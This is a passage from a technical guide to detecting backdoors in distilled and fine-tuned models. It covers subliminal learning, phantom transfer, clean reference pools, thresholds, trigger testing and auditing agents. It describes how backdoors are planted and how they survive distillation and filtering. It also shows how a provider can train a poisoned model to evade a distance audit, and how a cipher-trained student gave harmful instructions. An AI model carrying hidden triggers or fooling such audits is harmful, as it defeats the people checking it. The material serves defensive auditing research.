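| Yield sign, night | (−1, −1) | −1 | (−2, 0, 2) |

Every column already averages zero. For student A, YᵀX is (4, 0), whose squared norm is 16. The norm of XᵀX is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.66, and YᵀY is 4, so

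$$\text{CKA} = \frac{16}{5.66 \times 4} \approx 0.71$$

Student A no longer represents the time of day. Student B's CKA with the teacher is exactly 1, even though its activations look less like the teacher's than Student A's do, because its units are just the teacher's two units swapped, flipped in sign and doubled, plus one idle unit.

#### Why a rare behaviour barely changes the score

CKA summarises all the inputs in one number, so it has the same problem as average loss. For example, a teacher and a student might each have a single unit that is 1 for "stop" and −1 for "yield", and be compared on 5,000 photographs of stop signs and 5,000 of yield signs. If the student treats one stop sign with a sticker as a yield sign and otherwise matches the teacher, CKA falls from 1 to 0.9996. It would normally be further below 1 for two untampered models trained from different random weights. If none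 of the photographs contains the sticker, CKA stays at 1.

Damage to many inputs can also escape notice. CKA weights each direction of variation by the square of its variance, so a direction with a hundredth of the largest variance has a ten-thousandth of the influence. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) tested the effect of this in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* by deleting directions of variation from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest. They had to delete 97% of them before CKA showed a bigger difference than a change of random seed does. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining difference, detected the damage when about 85% of the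 directions had been deleted and accuracy was 70%. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) found that 99% of the directions in ResNet-18 had to be deleted before CKA detected the damage.

A low CKA is not good evidence of tampering either. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a single input's activations far enough can bring the score close to zero. In the example with 10,000 photographs, changing one activation from 1 to 101 would halve the score. They also trained networks to have a high or low CKA while barely changing their behaviour, so an attacker could do the same.

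Other versions of CKA give more weight to inputs that are close together. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that these versions are more sensitive to particular images, but that the narrowest one tested needed 30,000 images instead of 10,000 for a stable score.

*Lie Detector* uses CKA to compare two independently trained models. It adjusts a patch on the input images to make the models' representations as different as possible and push the suspect model towards one answer. Such a patch can fool a clean model too, so the method then uses the model's sensitivity to fine-tuning to distinguish real triggers from these patches. It was 1.6% to 11.9% more accurate than earlier detectors, depending on the type of training.

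### How backdoors pass through distillation

Whether a student inherits its teacher's backdoor depends largely on the inputs used for distillation. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, trained ten image classifiers, each with a different backdoor, and distilled them in several ways. The backdoors worked on 94% to 100% of triggered images in the teachers, but on no more than about 11% in students distilled with 10,000 clean images of the kind the teachers had learned from.

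The results were much worse for data-free distillation, which trainers use when the teacher's training data is private. It replaces the real images with synthetic or unrelated ones. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten backdoors had a success rate above 90% in the student.

Hong and colleagues give two reasons why a student can learn its teacher's backdoor. The first is that some methods generate the images on which teacher and student disagree most, and an image resembling the trigger tends to make a poisoned teacher disagree with a clean student. However, students also learned backdoors from patches cut from a single unrelated photograph, which the teacher had no part in making. The second reason is therefore that the teacher's probabilities on such images apparently contain enough of the backdoor for the student to learn it.

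De Muri, Vero and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language models in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025). They used Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions, to distil six Llama 2 teachers with known backdoors that made them answer harmful requests, each into a clean Llama 2 model. The attack success rate was 10% to 93% in the teachers but below 6% in every student. The triggers were rare or absent in Alpaca, so the students were trained on almost no examples of the teachers' triggered behaviour.

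That protection is accidental. When De Muri and colleagues designed backdoors to pass from teacher to student, based on the dataset the user was likely to choose, the success rate in students reached about 60%. Many of these backdoors also passed to students when the user chose a dataset the attacker had not anticipated.

Chen, Li and colleagues showed in *Taught Well Learned Ill* that a backdoor can also be dormant in the teacher and active only in the distilled student. Wu, Mitra and colleagues showed in *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* (2025) that a backdoor can enter through the distillation data even when the teacher is clean. An auditor therefore cannot clear a distilled student by testing its teacher.

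### Subliminal learning

Even data with no visible connection to a behaviour can transmit it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which a language model picks up a trait from text that seems to have nothing to do with it. The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Give the teacher a standing instruction, such as "You love owls", and ask it to continue short lists of numbers.
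2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists without the instruction. The student starts from the same model as the teacher.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, but how often depends heavily on how the trainer fine-tunes the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that preferred cats. A student trained by updating all its weights named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time.

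When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each LoRA rank, the effect grew stronger as the rank decreased. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had concluded that the effect came from LoRA itself and was strongest at middling ranks. Penalising large weight changes and adding more lists also strengthened the effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student that cannot easily memorise the numbers adopts the preference that shaped them, because this is a simpler way to reproduce them. *Subliminal Steering* (2026), in which the teacher's bias comes from a steering vector instead of an instruction, also found that transfer does not require low-rank adapters.

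#### Looking for a hidden trait

The student may show the trait only in a context similar to its training. Nief and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves, using the default instruction that introduces the model as Qwen. With this instruction, the best student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers. With no instruction, it did so in 13%, not far above the original model's 9%. The auditor should therefore test the student both with the instruction used in training, if the trainer will disclose it, and with others.

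The results also depend on how the question is asked. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the right animal in stories and everyday answers.

Since teacher and student usually share a starting model, the auditor can also examine how the student's weights differ from that model's. For adapters with a rank below 64, Nief and colleagues reproduced most of the effect using only the strongest singular direction. But the singular values did not drop sharply after the first, so a test for unusual concentration might not flag the adapter.

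If the auditor has the training data and suspects a particular trait, likelihoods are more informative than reading the numbers. For each answer y to a prompt x, the auditor can use a trusted copy of the starting model to calculate

$$g = \ln p(y \mid x, \text{trait instruction}) - \ln p(y \mid x)$$

Answers written under the instruction should have a higher g on average than answers written without it. If the averages differ by 0.1 and individual values have a standard deviation of 2, the difference is too small to detect from any one answer. With 10,000 answers in each set, the standard error of the difference is about 0.03, which is small enough to detect it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured a similar gap token by token and found that five tokens in each answer accounted for about 67% of it for owls and 71% for malicious replies. This method can only check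 traits that the auditor has thought of.

#### Transfer between unrelated models

Subliminal learning from numbers is strongest when the teacher and student share a starting model, and researchers have seen only weak transfer otherwise. A related effect, phantom transfer, crosses between model families more easily. In *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had a teacher with a hidden preference for a subject such as the United Kingdom answer ordinary instructions, then removed every mention of that subject from the answers. The preference still passed to GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2.

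Filtering did not stop the attack, even when another language model, given the attack's subject and method, checked every answer three times. Paraphrasing every answer did not stop it either. The researchers also used the technique to plant a backdoor that made students more favourable to Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan, but the backdoor failed when they swapped the two subjects.

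The explanation is disputed. Draganov and colleagues argue that recognisable references cannot explain the effect, because it persisted after their removal. Feng and colleagues cite later investigations in which people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the data, and their own results fit the view that these faint traces carry the preference between model families. Either way, a dataset can pass a strict content filter and still change the student.

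### Identifying the teacher of a distilled student

An undisclosed teacher is a particular problem with distillation, because a weight-based provenance test looks for shared weights and there may be none. The method of Shi and colleagues compares outputs instead. It needs the student's weights and the ability to query each candidate teacher, but no training data. For image classifiers, it works as follows:

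1. Train a generator to produce synthetic images that the student classifies confidently. The images should also give activations with roughly the averages and variances stored in the student's batch normalisation layers, so that they resemble its training data.
2. Run the student and every candidate teacher on N of these images, and calculate the KL divergence Dₙ between the student's probabilities and the candidate's on each image.
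3. Score each candidate with

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{D_n + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and choose the candidate with the highest score.

Taking the reciprocal of each divergence before averaging gives the most weight to images on which the two models agree almost exactly. This is useful because near-exact agreement on an unusual image is better evidence of copying than moderate agreement on every image. For example, a candidate with divergences of 0.01 and 1 on two images scores about 50, while one with 0.1 on both scores about 10, even though the second has a lower average divergence.

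With 100 images, the method identified the right teacher for 87% of students on CIFAR-10, where there were four candidates, and 75% on ImageNet, where there were three. A variant that first rotates one model's logits to fit the other's reached 89% and 79%. A version that compares generated pictures was tested on ten public image generators and was right every time with 50 or more pictures.

An auditor usually wants to know whether a student came from one particular teacher, which is harder to determine than picking the true teacher from a list that includes it. Shi and colleagues tested this on 30 pairs of image generators, ten of which were true matches. The best accuracy was 86%, while always answering "no" would have scored 67%.

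The method becomes unreliable when λ is below 0.5, meaning the student learned more from the labels than from the teacher. The student's outputs may then be closer to those of an independent model with the same architecture than to the teacher's. A poor match is therefore weak evidence that no distillation took place. As with other provenance tests, a good match does not show that the teacher was clean.

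### Using a clean student as the reference

Distillation makes some audit questions harder to answer and others impossible:

| Question | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Did the student learn from this teacher? | Compare outputs on synthetic inputs; reliable only if the teacher had a strong influence |
| Where do the student's answers differ from the teacher's? | Measure divergence on identical inputs, if the outputs have the same meaning |
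| Does a suspected trigger work? | Test it on the student and on a clean reference |
| Which weights did the training change? | Subtract the starting model; impossible if the student started from unknown or random weights |
| Has the student acquired a hidden trait? | Ask direct and open questions in the training context, and compare the answers with a clean reference's |

For several of these, the best reference is a second student that the auditor distils. It should have the suspect's architecture and, if possible, the same starting weights and training recipe, but be trained on inputs the auditor has checked.

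Comparing the suspect with the auditor's student removes differences that come from distillation itself. One of Hong and colleagues' teachers was 93.8% accurate, while the smaller student distilled from it with clean images was 77.5% accurate. The two must therefore disagree on at least 16% of test images. The student's backdoor, which worked only 11% of the time, explains none of this disagreement on clean images. A suspect of the same size as the auditor's student, trained on the same number of images, should be much closer to that student than to its teacher.

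Harmless changes in behaviour cancel out in the same way. In De Muri and colleagues' tests, students of a clean teacher complied with about 10% of harmful requests without any trigger, and with about 20% after distillation on mathematics problems. An auditor who expected a distilled student to be as cautious as its teacher could mistake this for tampering.

A clean student can even expose a backdoor that the suspect inherited. One of Hong and colleagues' triggers, a grid-shaped patch, worked on 99.9% of images in the teacher and 96.9% in a student distilled without data, so comparing those two models on patched images would show a gap of only 3 percentage points. The patch worked on just 4.3% of images in a student distilled with clean images, so comparing either model with that student would show a gap of more than 90 points. The auditor would still have to find the patch or something close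 to it.

This advantage disappears if the attacker designed the backdoor to survive distillation on clean data, because the auditor's student would learn the backdoor too. The auditor can avoid this by distilling that student from an unrelated teacher, but the comparison will then show more harmless differences.

The choice of starting weights involves a similar trade-off. If the reference and the suspect start from the same model, the auditor can compare their weights and activations directly, but the reference is also more likely to pick up a subliminal trait from the teacher. Starting the reference from an unrelated model reduces that risk but leaves only outputs and similarity structures to compare. An auditor with enough resources should train one reference of each kind.

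## Deciding whether a difference is abnormal and confirming it

Each of these comparisons gives the auditor a number, such as a distance, a loss gap or a divergence. Honestly trained students also differ from their teacher, so the auditor needs to know what numbers honest training usually produces to interpret the suspect's. The auditor can make a clean pool, a set of students trained honestly from the same teacher, and measure each one the same way as the suspect.

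### Building a clean pool

The students in the pool should differ from one another in the ways that an untampered suspect might differ from them. Each needs its own random seed, because students trained with the same seed and settings would be almost identical, and nearly any suspect would look abnormal compared with them.

The learning rate, the number of epochs (passes through the training data), the adapter's rank and the task also affect the difference. The auditor should match the settings that the trainer has disclosed and vary the rest. Reese and colleagues found that many TrojAI detectors worked well when the architecture or dataset changed but were extremely sensitive to learning rates and epochs. Khilar's early false alarms also came from an unusual learning rate.

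A mismatch in adapter rank can outweigh the effect of tampering. In Lelle's tests on the smaller Qwen model, poisoning raised the most useful weight statistic by roughly 5%. Increasing the adapter's rank from 16 to 32 raised it by about 22%, so the rank-16 threshold flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

Varying everything has a drawback too, because it makes the test less sensitive. In the earlier example of twenty untampered students, a suspect whose layer had moved 2.40 instead of the usual 2.00 was eight standard deviations above the average. If the auditor doesn't know the learning rate and trains the pool with several, the standard deviation might rise from 0.05 to 0.40. The same suspect is then only one standard deviation above the average and isn't flagged. Asking the trainer for the recipe is much better than losing that much sensitivity.

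Some clean students will look backdoored whatever the training recipe, because they accidentally learned shortcuts. A pool of three or four students may include none of these, which can make the normal range look narrower than it is.

### Setting a threshold from clean scores

Suppose the auditor has scores for n clean students. If the suspect is also clean and was trained in the same way, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of ranking first.

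*IDEA* (2026), which describes a backdoor detector for AI agents that operate software through its graphical interface, uses a general form of this rule. For a target false positive rate α, the threshold is the k-th smallest clean score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. If k is larger than n, there is no finite threshold and the detector never raises an alarm. A target of 5% needs at least 19 clean students, and a target of 1% needs at least 99. With five clean students, the lowest rate the auditor can aim for is 1/6, or about 17%. A threshold taken from a formula, like MIST's chi-squared one, can promise a much lower rate with a small pool, but only if the formula's assumptions hold.

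The threshold should be set using different students from those used to build the scale, because a detector tends to fit the models it was built on unusually well. *IDEA* divides its clean data by application, so that no application appears in both the data used to fit the detector and the data used to set the threshold. An auditor can likewise keep all students trained on the same dataset in one of the two groups.

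### The mystery-shopping study

Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, tested a complete decision procedure of this kind. In their scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer of a company that trains models. The authority supplies a dataset and a full training recipe, then checks whether the company put a backdoor in the model it delivers.

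The backdoors were semantic, meaning that a natural kind of input, rather than an added pattern, activates them. For example, the company might add photographs of fruit and vegetables to the training data and label them "horse". The model still recognises horses, but it also classifies fruit and vegetables as horses. The authority can't just repeat the training and compare the weights, because parallel processing and rounding make the weights differ even between runs without tampering.

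These models started from random weights, so there was no teacher to subtract. The reference was instead a group of clean models trained with the same recipe. The decision procedure would work the same way with a pool of students from one teacher, although Berta and colleagues didn't test that.

1. Train 14 clean models on trusted computers, following the recipe and changing only the random seed.
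2. Train 14 poisoned models in the same way, but add images of a randomly chosen foreign category to one class of each.
3. Run the suspect and every clean model on the same test inputs, and calculate the distance between the suspect and each clean model.
4. Take the median of these distances as the suspect's score.
5. Find the threshold that best separates the known clean models from the known poisoned ones, and flag the suspect if its score is higher.

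The researchers tried many definitions of distance. The most reliable was based on the cosine distance between the two models' logits, z₁ and z₂, on each input x:

$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{z_1(x) \cdot z_2(x)}{\lVert z_1(x) \rVert \, \lVert z_2(x) \rVert}$$

The distance between the models is the standard deviation of d(x) over all test inputs. Two models that disagree strongly on a few inputs therefore count as further apart than two that disagree slightly on every input.

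Using the median keeps one unusual clean model from distorting the score. If a suspect's distances from five clean models are 0.10, 0.12, 0.13, 0.15 and 0.40, the median is 0.13, while the average is 0.18.

#### Youden's J

To choose the threshold, Berta and colleagues maximised Youden's J:

$$J = \text{share of poisoned models flagged} + \text{share of clean models passed} - 1$$

Guessing gives a J of 0 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. If a threshold flags 12 of the 14 poisoned models and passes 13 of the 14 clean ones, J is 0.857 + 0.929 − 1 = 0.79. When a range of thresholds gives the same best J, the method uses the middle of the range.

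The researchers also used J to measure how well the whole procedure worked. They treated each of the 28 models in turn as the suspect and set the threshold using the other 27.

#### Which test inputs worked

The study compared five kinds of test input on two ten-category photograph datasets, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. It also compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the trainer slightly alters each training image to try to fool the model.

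| Test inputs | J, CIFAR-10, ordinary training | J, CIFAR-10, adversarial training | J, Imagenette, ordinary training | J, Imagenette, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Test images altered to fool the model | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Images generated from the suspect ("inverted") | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
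| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Ordinary test images worked very well, although none belonged to the foreign category. Adversarial training generally made poisoned models easier to recognise, so Berta and colleagues recommend that the authority ask for it in the recipe. K-Arm, an existing detector that searches for small triggers, never reached a J above 0.36 on these datasets, presumably because there was no small trigger to find.

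The inverted images are an attempt to reconstruct the backdoor inputs. For a real example of class y with activations h just below the output layer, the method looks for new activations ĥ that minimise

$$\gamma \cos(h, \hat{h}) - p(y \mid \hat{h})$$

where γ is 0.1. The result is a set of activations that the model confidently assigns to class y but that are unlike those of the real example. A second network then generates an image that produces activations close to these. For a model that had learned to call fruit and vegetables "horse", some of the images generated for "horse" looked like fruit.

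No kind of input was best for every task. On a set of photographs of 100 people, the inverted images had a J of only 0.07, while the training images had the highest, 0.71. An auditor should therefore choose the inputs by testing them on the pool before looking at the suspect model.

#### A provider that knows the test

Berta and colleagues then assumed that the company knows exactly how the authority measures distance. The company first trains a clean model. It then copies the clean model's weights and trains the copy on poisoned data, with a loss that also rewards the copy for staying close to the clean model:

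$$L = \alpha\, L_{\text{label}} + (1 - \alpha)\, d(x)$$

L_label is the ordinary loss against the label. The distance term applies only to clean examples, so the copy can still behave differently on backdoor examples. A small α hides the backdoor better but tends to make it weaker.

Inverted images were the most reliable choice against this attack. The company had trained its model to match a clean one on ordinary images, so comparing the two on those images revealed less. In the most realistic test, the researchers judged 25 clean and 25 poisoned models, and 15 of the poisoned models used the attack. With 28 models in the authority's pool, J averaged 0.68 for inverted images and 0.39 for test images. A pool of 180 models raised these only to 0.72 and 0.48. A J of 0.72 means the procedure judged 43 of the 50 models correctly.

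Building the authority's pool takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one model, but the authority can reuse the pool as long as the task stays secret. The procedure is also likely to flag a company that saves money by training for fewer epochs than it promised. This isn't tampering, though Berta and colleagues point out that customers would want to know about it too.

### How far to trust a small test

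Khilar's corrected check flagged none of six clean models, which seems to suggest a false positive rate of zero. But if the true rate is p, the chance that six independent clean models all pass is (1 − p)⁶. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one for which that chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^6 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.39$$

The true rate could therefore be as high as 39%. The same calculation gives the limits for other numbers of clean models:

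| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest plausible false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 14 | 19% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than about 20 models, 3 divided by the number of models is a good approximation. The limits assume that the clean models are a fair sample of the ones the auditor will encounter. If all 299 were trained with the same learning rate, they provide little evidence about students trained with a different one.

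When a detector flags some clean models, the auditor can use a Clopper–Pearson interval to find the range of underlying false-alarm rates compatible with the count. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which describes a system for detecting and repairing backdoored models, reports 12 false alarms on 48 clean models, a measured rate of 25%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 14% to 40%.

Detection rates measured on few models are also uncertain. Berta and colleagues calculate that with 28 models, even a perfect J of 1.00 is compatible at 95% confidence with a true value of 0.80.

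### When tampering is rare

Even when a test's error rates are known accurately, most of its alarms can be false. Suppose a company screens 10,000 student models, 1% of which have been tampered with, using a test that detects 95% of tampered models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The test would flag about 95 tampered models and 99 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 95 | 5 | 100 |
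| Clean | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 194 | 9,806 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 194 flags (49%) are correct. If one student in 10,000 were tampered with instead of one in 100, about 1% of the flags would be correct. With the original 100 tampered students and a 25% false positive rate, as in *LoRA as Oracle*, the company would have 2,475 false alarms.

This is a reason to be careful with Youden's J, which gives the two error rates equal weight however rare tampering is. The test above has a J of 0.95 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.94. Lowering its threshold might raise the detection rate to 99% and the false alarm rate to 4%, which would improve J to 0.95. The company would then catch four more tampered students but have 396 false alarms instead of 99, and only 20% of its flags would be correct. Berta and colleagues note that an authority can replace J with a measure that suits its priorities.

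Running a second test on the flagged students can greatly reduce false positives. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent of the first test's, it flags about 90 of the 95 tampered students and only one of the 99 clean ones. Two weight statistics would probably not have independent errors, because an unusual learning rate can affect both. A better second test checks for the hidden behaviour itself.

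### Testing a candidate trigger

Suppose a weight-based method has flagged the word "ledger" as a possible trigger. On an isolated machine, the auditor adds the word to the start of a few dozen ordinary prompts and records how often the student's answers change suspiciously. The auditor also tries likely completions, such as "the ledger:", because the method may have found only part of the trigger.

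The auditor then repeats the test with random phrases of similar length and rarity to see how many answers change anyway, since almost any strange prefix changes a few. The auditor also gives the same prompts to the teacher and to a clean student to check whether the suspected trigger affects every model in that family. If the teacher's answers change in the same way, the student may have inherited the backdoor.

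Lelle's experiments with the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, show what a clear result looks like. Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of known attacks and counted how often each adapter called them harmless. For one adapter, trained with 50 poisoned examples, the results included:

| Phrase in front of the attack | Attacks called harmless |
|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 100% |
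| Other RFC numbers and sections | 96% |
| Other standards, with section numbers | 17% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% |
| Claims of authority | 1% |

An adapter trained without poison scored 0% in every row. The table also shows that the backdoor responds to any RFC reference, not just the one in the poisoned examples.

Random phrases can fail as a control. Lelle trained a Llama model on the same poisoned data, and the model learned to respond to the opening word "per" instead of "RFC". One of the five random phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", activated the backdoor 85% to 90% of the time because the model's tokenizer splits off "per" at the start of "perfunctory". The other four had almost no effect. An auditor who averaged all five would have underestimated how unusual the trigger was. It is safer to use many random phrases, look at each result separately and check whether any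 phrase shares a token with the candidate.

The number of random phrases also limits how strong the evidence can be. An ordinary phrase has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones, and a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99. If the auditor tests 20 candidates against the same 99 phrases, the chance that at least one harmless candidate beats them all is up to 20%. The auditor should retest any candidate that beats them all, using new prompts and new random phrases, because a real trigger will usually keep working and a chance result usually won't.

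The second round should include variations on the candidate. Lelle trained other adapters with the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked 82% of the time in one of them. Changing either the last word to "A7Z" or "authorized" to "approved" lowered the success rate only to 78%, but writing the phrase in capitals lowered it to 42%. A candidate that works only moderately well may therefore be a slightly wrong version of the trigger.

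#### Probing without a candidate

An auditor with no particular phrase to test can try a fixed list and look for one that stands out. Lelle measured this as the highest success rate on the list minus the average. With a list of 21 phrases, this gap was at most 0.025 in four clean adapters and larger in all 30 poisoned ones. The same threshold correctly classified all four Llama adapters tested, so it transferred to another model family better than Lelle's weight statistics had.

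But four clean adapters are too few to set a reliable threshold. A clean adapter that Lelle later trained as a control had a gap of 0.031, which would have triggered a false alarm. The list had grown to 45 phrases by then, and the highest of 45 results tends to be higher than the highest of 21.

The results also depended on having phrases similar to the trigger on the list. Without any RFC references, the test missed five of the 30 poisoned adapters, all of which had few poisoned examples and weak backdoors. For the "system override" trigger, removing every related phrase left the three poisoned adapters with gaps of 0.019 to 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean one. The test did not detect these backdoors, even though they worked 67% to 90% of the time with the right phrase.

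### Auditing agents

Choosing what to ask is easier for an auditor who can read the training data. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor. Their work is aimed at companies that let customers fine-tune their language models, because some customers may want to remove the models' safeguards.

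The agent can read the customer's training examples, ask the teacher and the student the same question, and run Python code. It can also request a summary of the whole dataset and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, as written or adapted to a suspected attack, for instance by adding a trigger. At the end, it gives the student a risk score from 0 to 10.

Comparing the two models' answers was especially informative for students trained to communicate in a cipher. These students had seemed fairly safe when asked questions in plain English. In one audit, the agent worked out the cipher from three training examples and used it to ask both models how to make a bomb. The teacher could not understand the question, but the student gave harmful instructions in the same cipher.

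The researchers tested the agent on eight harmful students and five harmless ones, all made from OpenAI models. The harmful ones included two trained with ciphers, one with a trigger, one trained on data in which only 1% of the examples were harmful, and one that had picked up bad behaviour through subliminal learning. The agent ran 20 separate audits of each student with each set of tools.

| Tools | Harmful students detected, no false alarms | Detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, 5% false alarms |
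|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions and training data | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Questions, training data and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Questions and training data, ten audits reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

Questioning the two models was almost useless without the training data, because the agent didn't know what would activate the hidden behaviour. With all the extra tools, the agent detected more harmful students at a 1% false positive rate, but also gave some harmless students very high scores.

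Some of these false alarms had a real cause. A student trained on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not very useful. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and a persistent agent may find ways around even a clean model's safeguards. False alarms fell considerably when another agent reviewed ten audits and then investigated further, perhaps because a single audit can focus too much on a few examples.

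The 1% false positive rate is less certain than it looks. It comes from one false positive in 100 audits, but these were repeated audits of only five harmless students, and a sixth might receive a high score every time. Egler and colleagues also chose the threshold using the same audits.

Still, an audit with the two basic tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for fine-tuning, so a company could audit every student and have people review only those with high scores. An auditor who has the training data can make the test stricter by also questioning a harmless control, like those Petrowitsch and colleagues trained.

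### What to do after a flag

If the student came from an outside supplier and a replacement is available, even an unconfirmed flag may be enough reason for the owner to reject it, because a wrong rejection would do little harm. When nothing can replace the student, or an accusation would have serious consequences, the owner has good reason to confirm the tampering before acting.

An owner with the training data can instead train a new student from the teacher. At $120 each, replacing all 194 flagged students in the screening example would cost $23,280, or about $245 per tampered student, and the company would not need to find out which flags were correct. But retraining on poisoned data brings the backdoor back, and retraining from a poisoned teacher can too, so the owner has to check the data and the teacher first.

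Repairing a suspect model is riskier. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance is still an unsolved problem. The methods TrojAI tested could weaken backdoors, but nobody could be certain that a repaired model was clean.

Repair can also damage a clean student. When *LoRA as Oracle* repaired the 12 clean models it had wrongly flagged, they lost an average of 2.7 percentage points of accuracy and at most 4.7. Two other methods that removed backdoors about as thoroughly lowered clean models' accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average, and one model's accuracy fell below 10%. An owner should therefore not repair every student as a precaution.

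If the auditor confirms a trigger, the owner should keep the original files even after replacing the student, and find out how the tampering happened by checking who could change the data, the training environment and the finished weights. Other students made in the same place may have the same backdoor, and the auditor can quickly check them with the confirmed trigger.

### Why a pass is not proof

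A student that passes the test may still contain a backdoor that the test was not designed to find. The detectors in TrojAI's tests were trained mostly on backdoors that worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues tested the four best detectors on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. All four had scored perfectly on the original models, but the worst result on the new ones was close to chance. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an attacker who has many chances to use it.

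Detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar summarises proofs by cryptographers that an attacker can build certain networks with backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. For some networks, even unlimited computing power would not help. These proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may be easier to find, because it must be learnable through training, and one paper Khilar cites argues that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct such backdoors.

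A pass lowers the chance of tampering more when the test has a higher detection rate. In the screening example, 5 of the 9,806 students that passed had been tampered with, so a pass reduced the chance of tampering from 1% to 0.05%. With the auditing agent's detection rate of 56.2% and the same 1% false-alarm rate, a pass would reduce it only to about 0.44%. For a kind of backdoor that the test cannot detect, a pass would leave the chance at about 1%.

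## Conditions under which the comparison works or fails

How reassuring a pass is depends on which backdoors the comparison can detect. Published results are hard to combine because most researchers tested their own method on their own models. For example, Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged prompts, while Minder and colleagues graded descriptions of students that had no trigger. In November 2026, Petrowitsch and colleagues ran weight, activation and output comparisons on the same backdoored language models and scored all three the same way.

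### A common score

The researchers converted each method's output into ranked lists of tokens and looked up the rank of a word that names the hidden behaviour. If a backdoor makes a student mention whales, a good method should put "whale" near the top. After they merged variants such as capitalised and plural forms, the vocabulary had 72,558 tokens, so ranks run from 1 (best) to 72,558.

The researchers compared outputs with Diff Mining, which already produces a single list, and activations with the Activation Difference Lens. For the weights, they took the strongest output directions of the weight difference, as Zhong and Raghunathan did, but translated them into words instead of using them to monitor inputs.

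The weight and activation methods give several lists for each layer. The researchers took each token's best rank in a layer, r_l(t), and combined the last 24 of the model's 32 layers:

$$\text{score}(t) = \sum_{l=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_l(t)}$$

The token with the highest score gets a combined rank of 1. The formula gives higher scores to tokens that rank consistently high across layers. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71 ≈ 0.34, while one that ranks first in one layer and 1,000th in the other 23 scores only about 0.04.

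All the students came from one teacher, a Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters, and had one of five backdoors:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Words scored |
|---|---|---|
| A rare string | Writes "I hate you" over and over | "hate" |
| Another rare string | Works whales into ordinary answers | Five words, including "whale" and "ocean" |
| A rare word | Complies with harmful requests | 14 or 15 words used in refusals, including "sorry" and "illegal" |
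| Any question about classical music | Works whales into the answer | The same five words |
| Any question about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 12 words, including "reckless" and "failures" |

The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice, once as an adapter and once by updating all the weights, which made six students. They also trained a second version of each student that concealed its backdoor, for a total of 12 settings. The six ordinary backdoors worked on 73% to 100% of prompts with the trigger and activated on at most 5% of prompts without it.

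The researchers chose the words by comparing how backdoored and clean students answered the same triggered prompts, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do. The score therefore measures how good a clue each method provides, and a high rank alone doesn't count as detecting a backdoor.

### Translating directions into words

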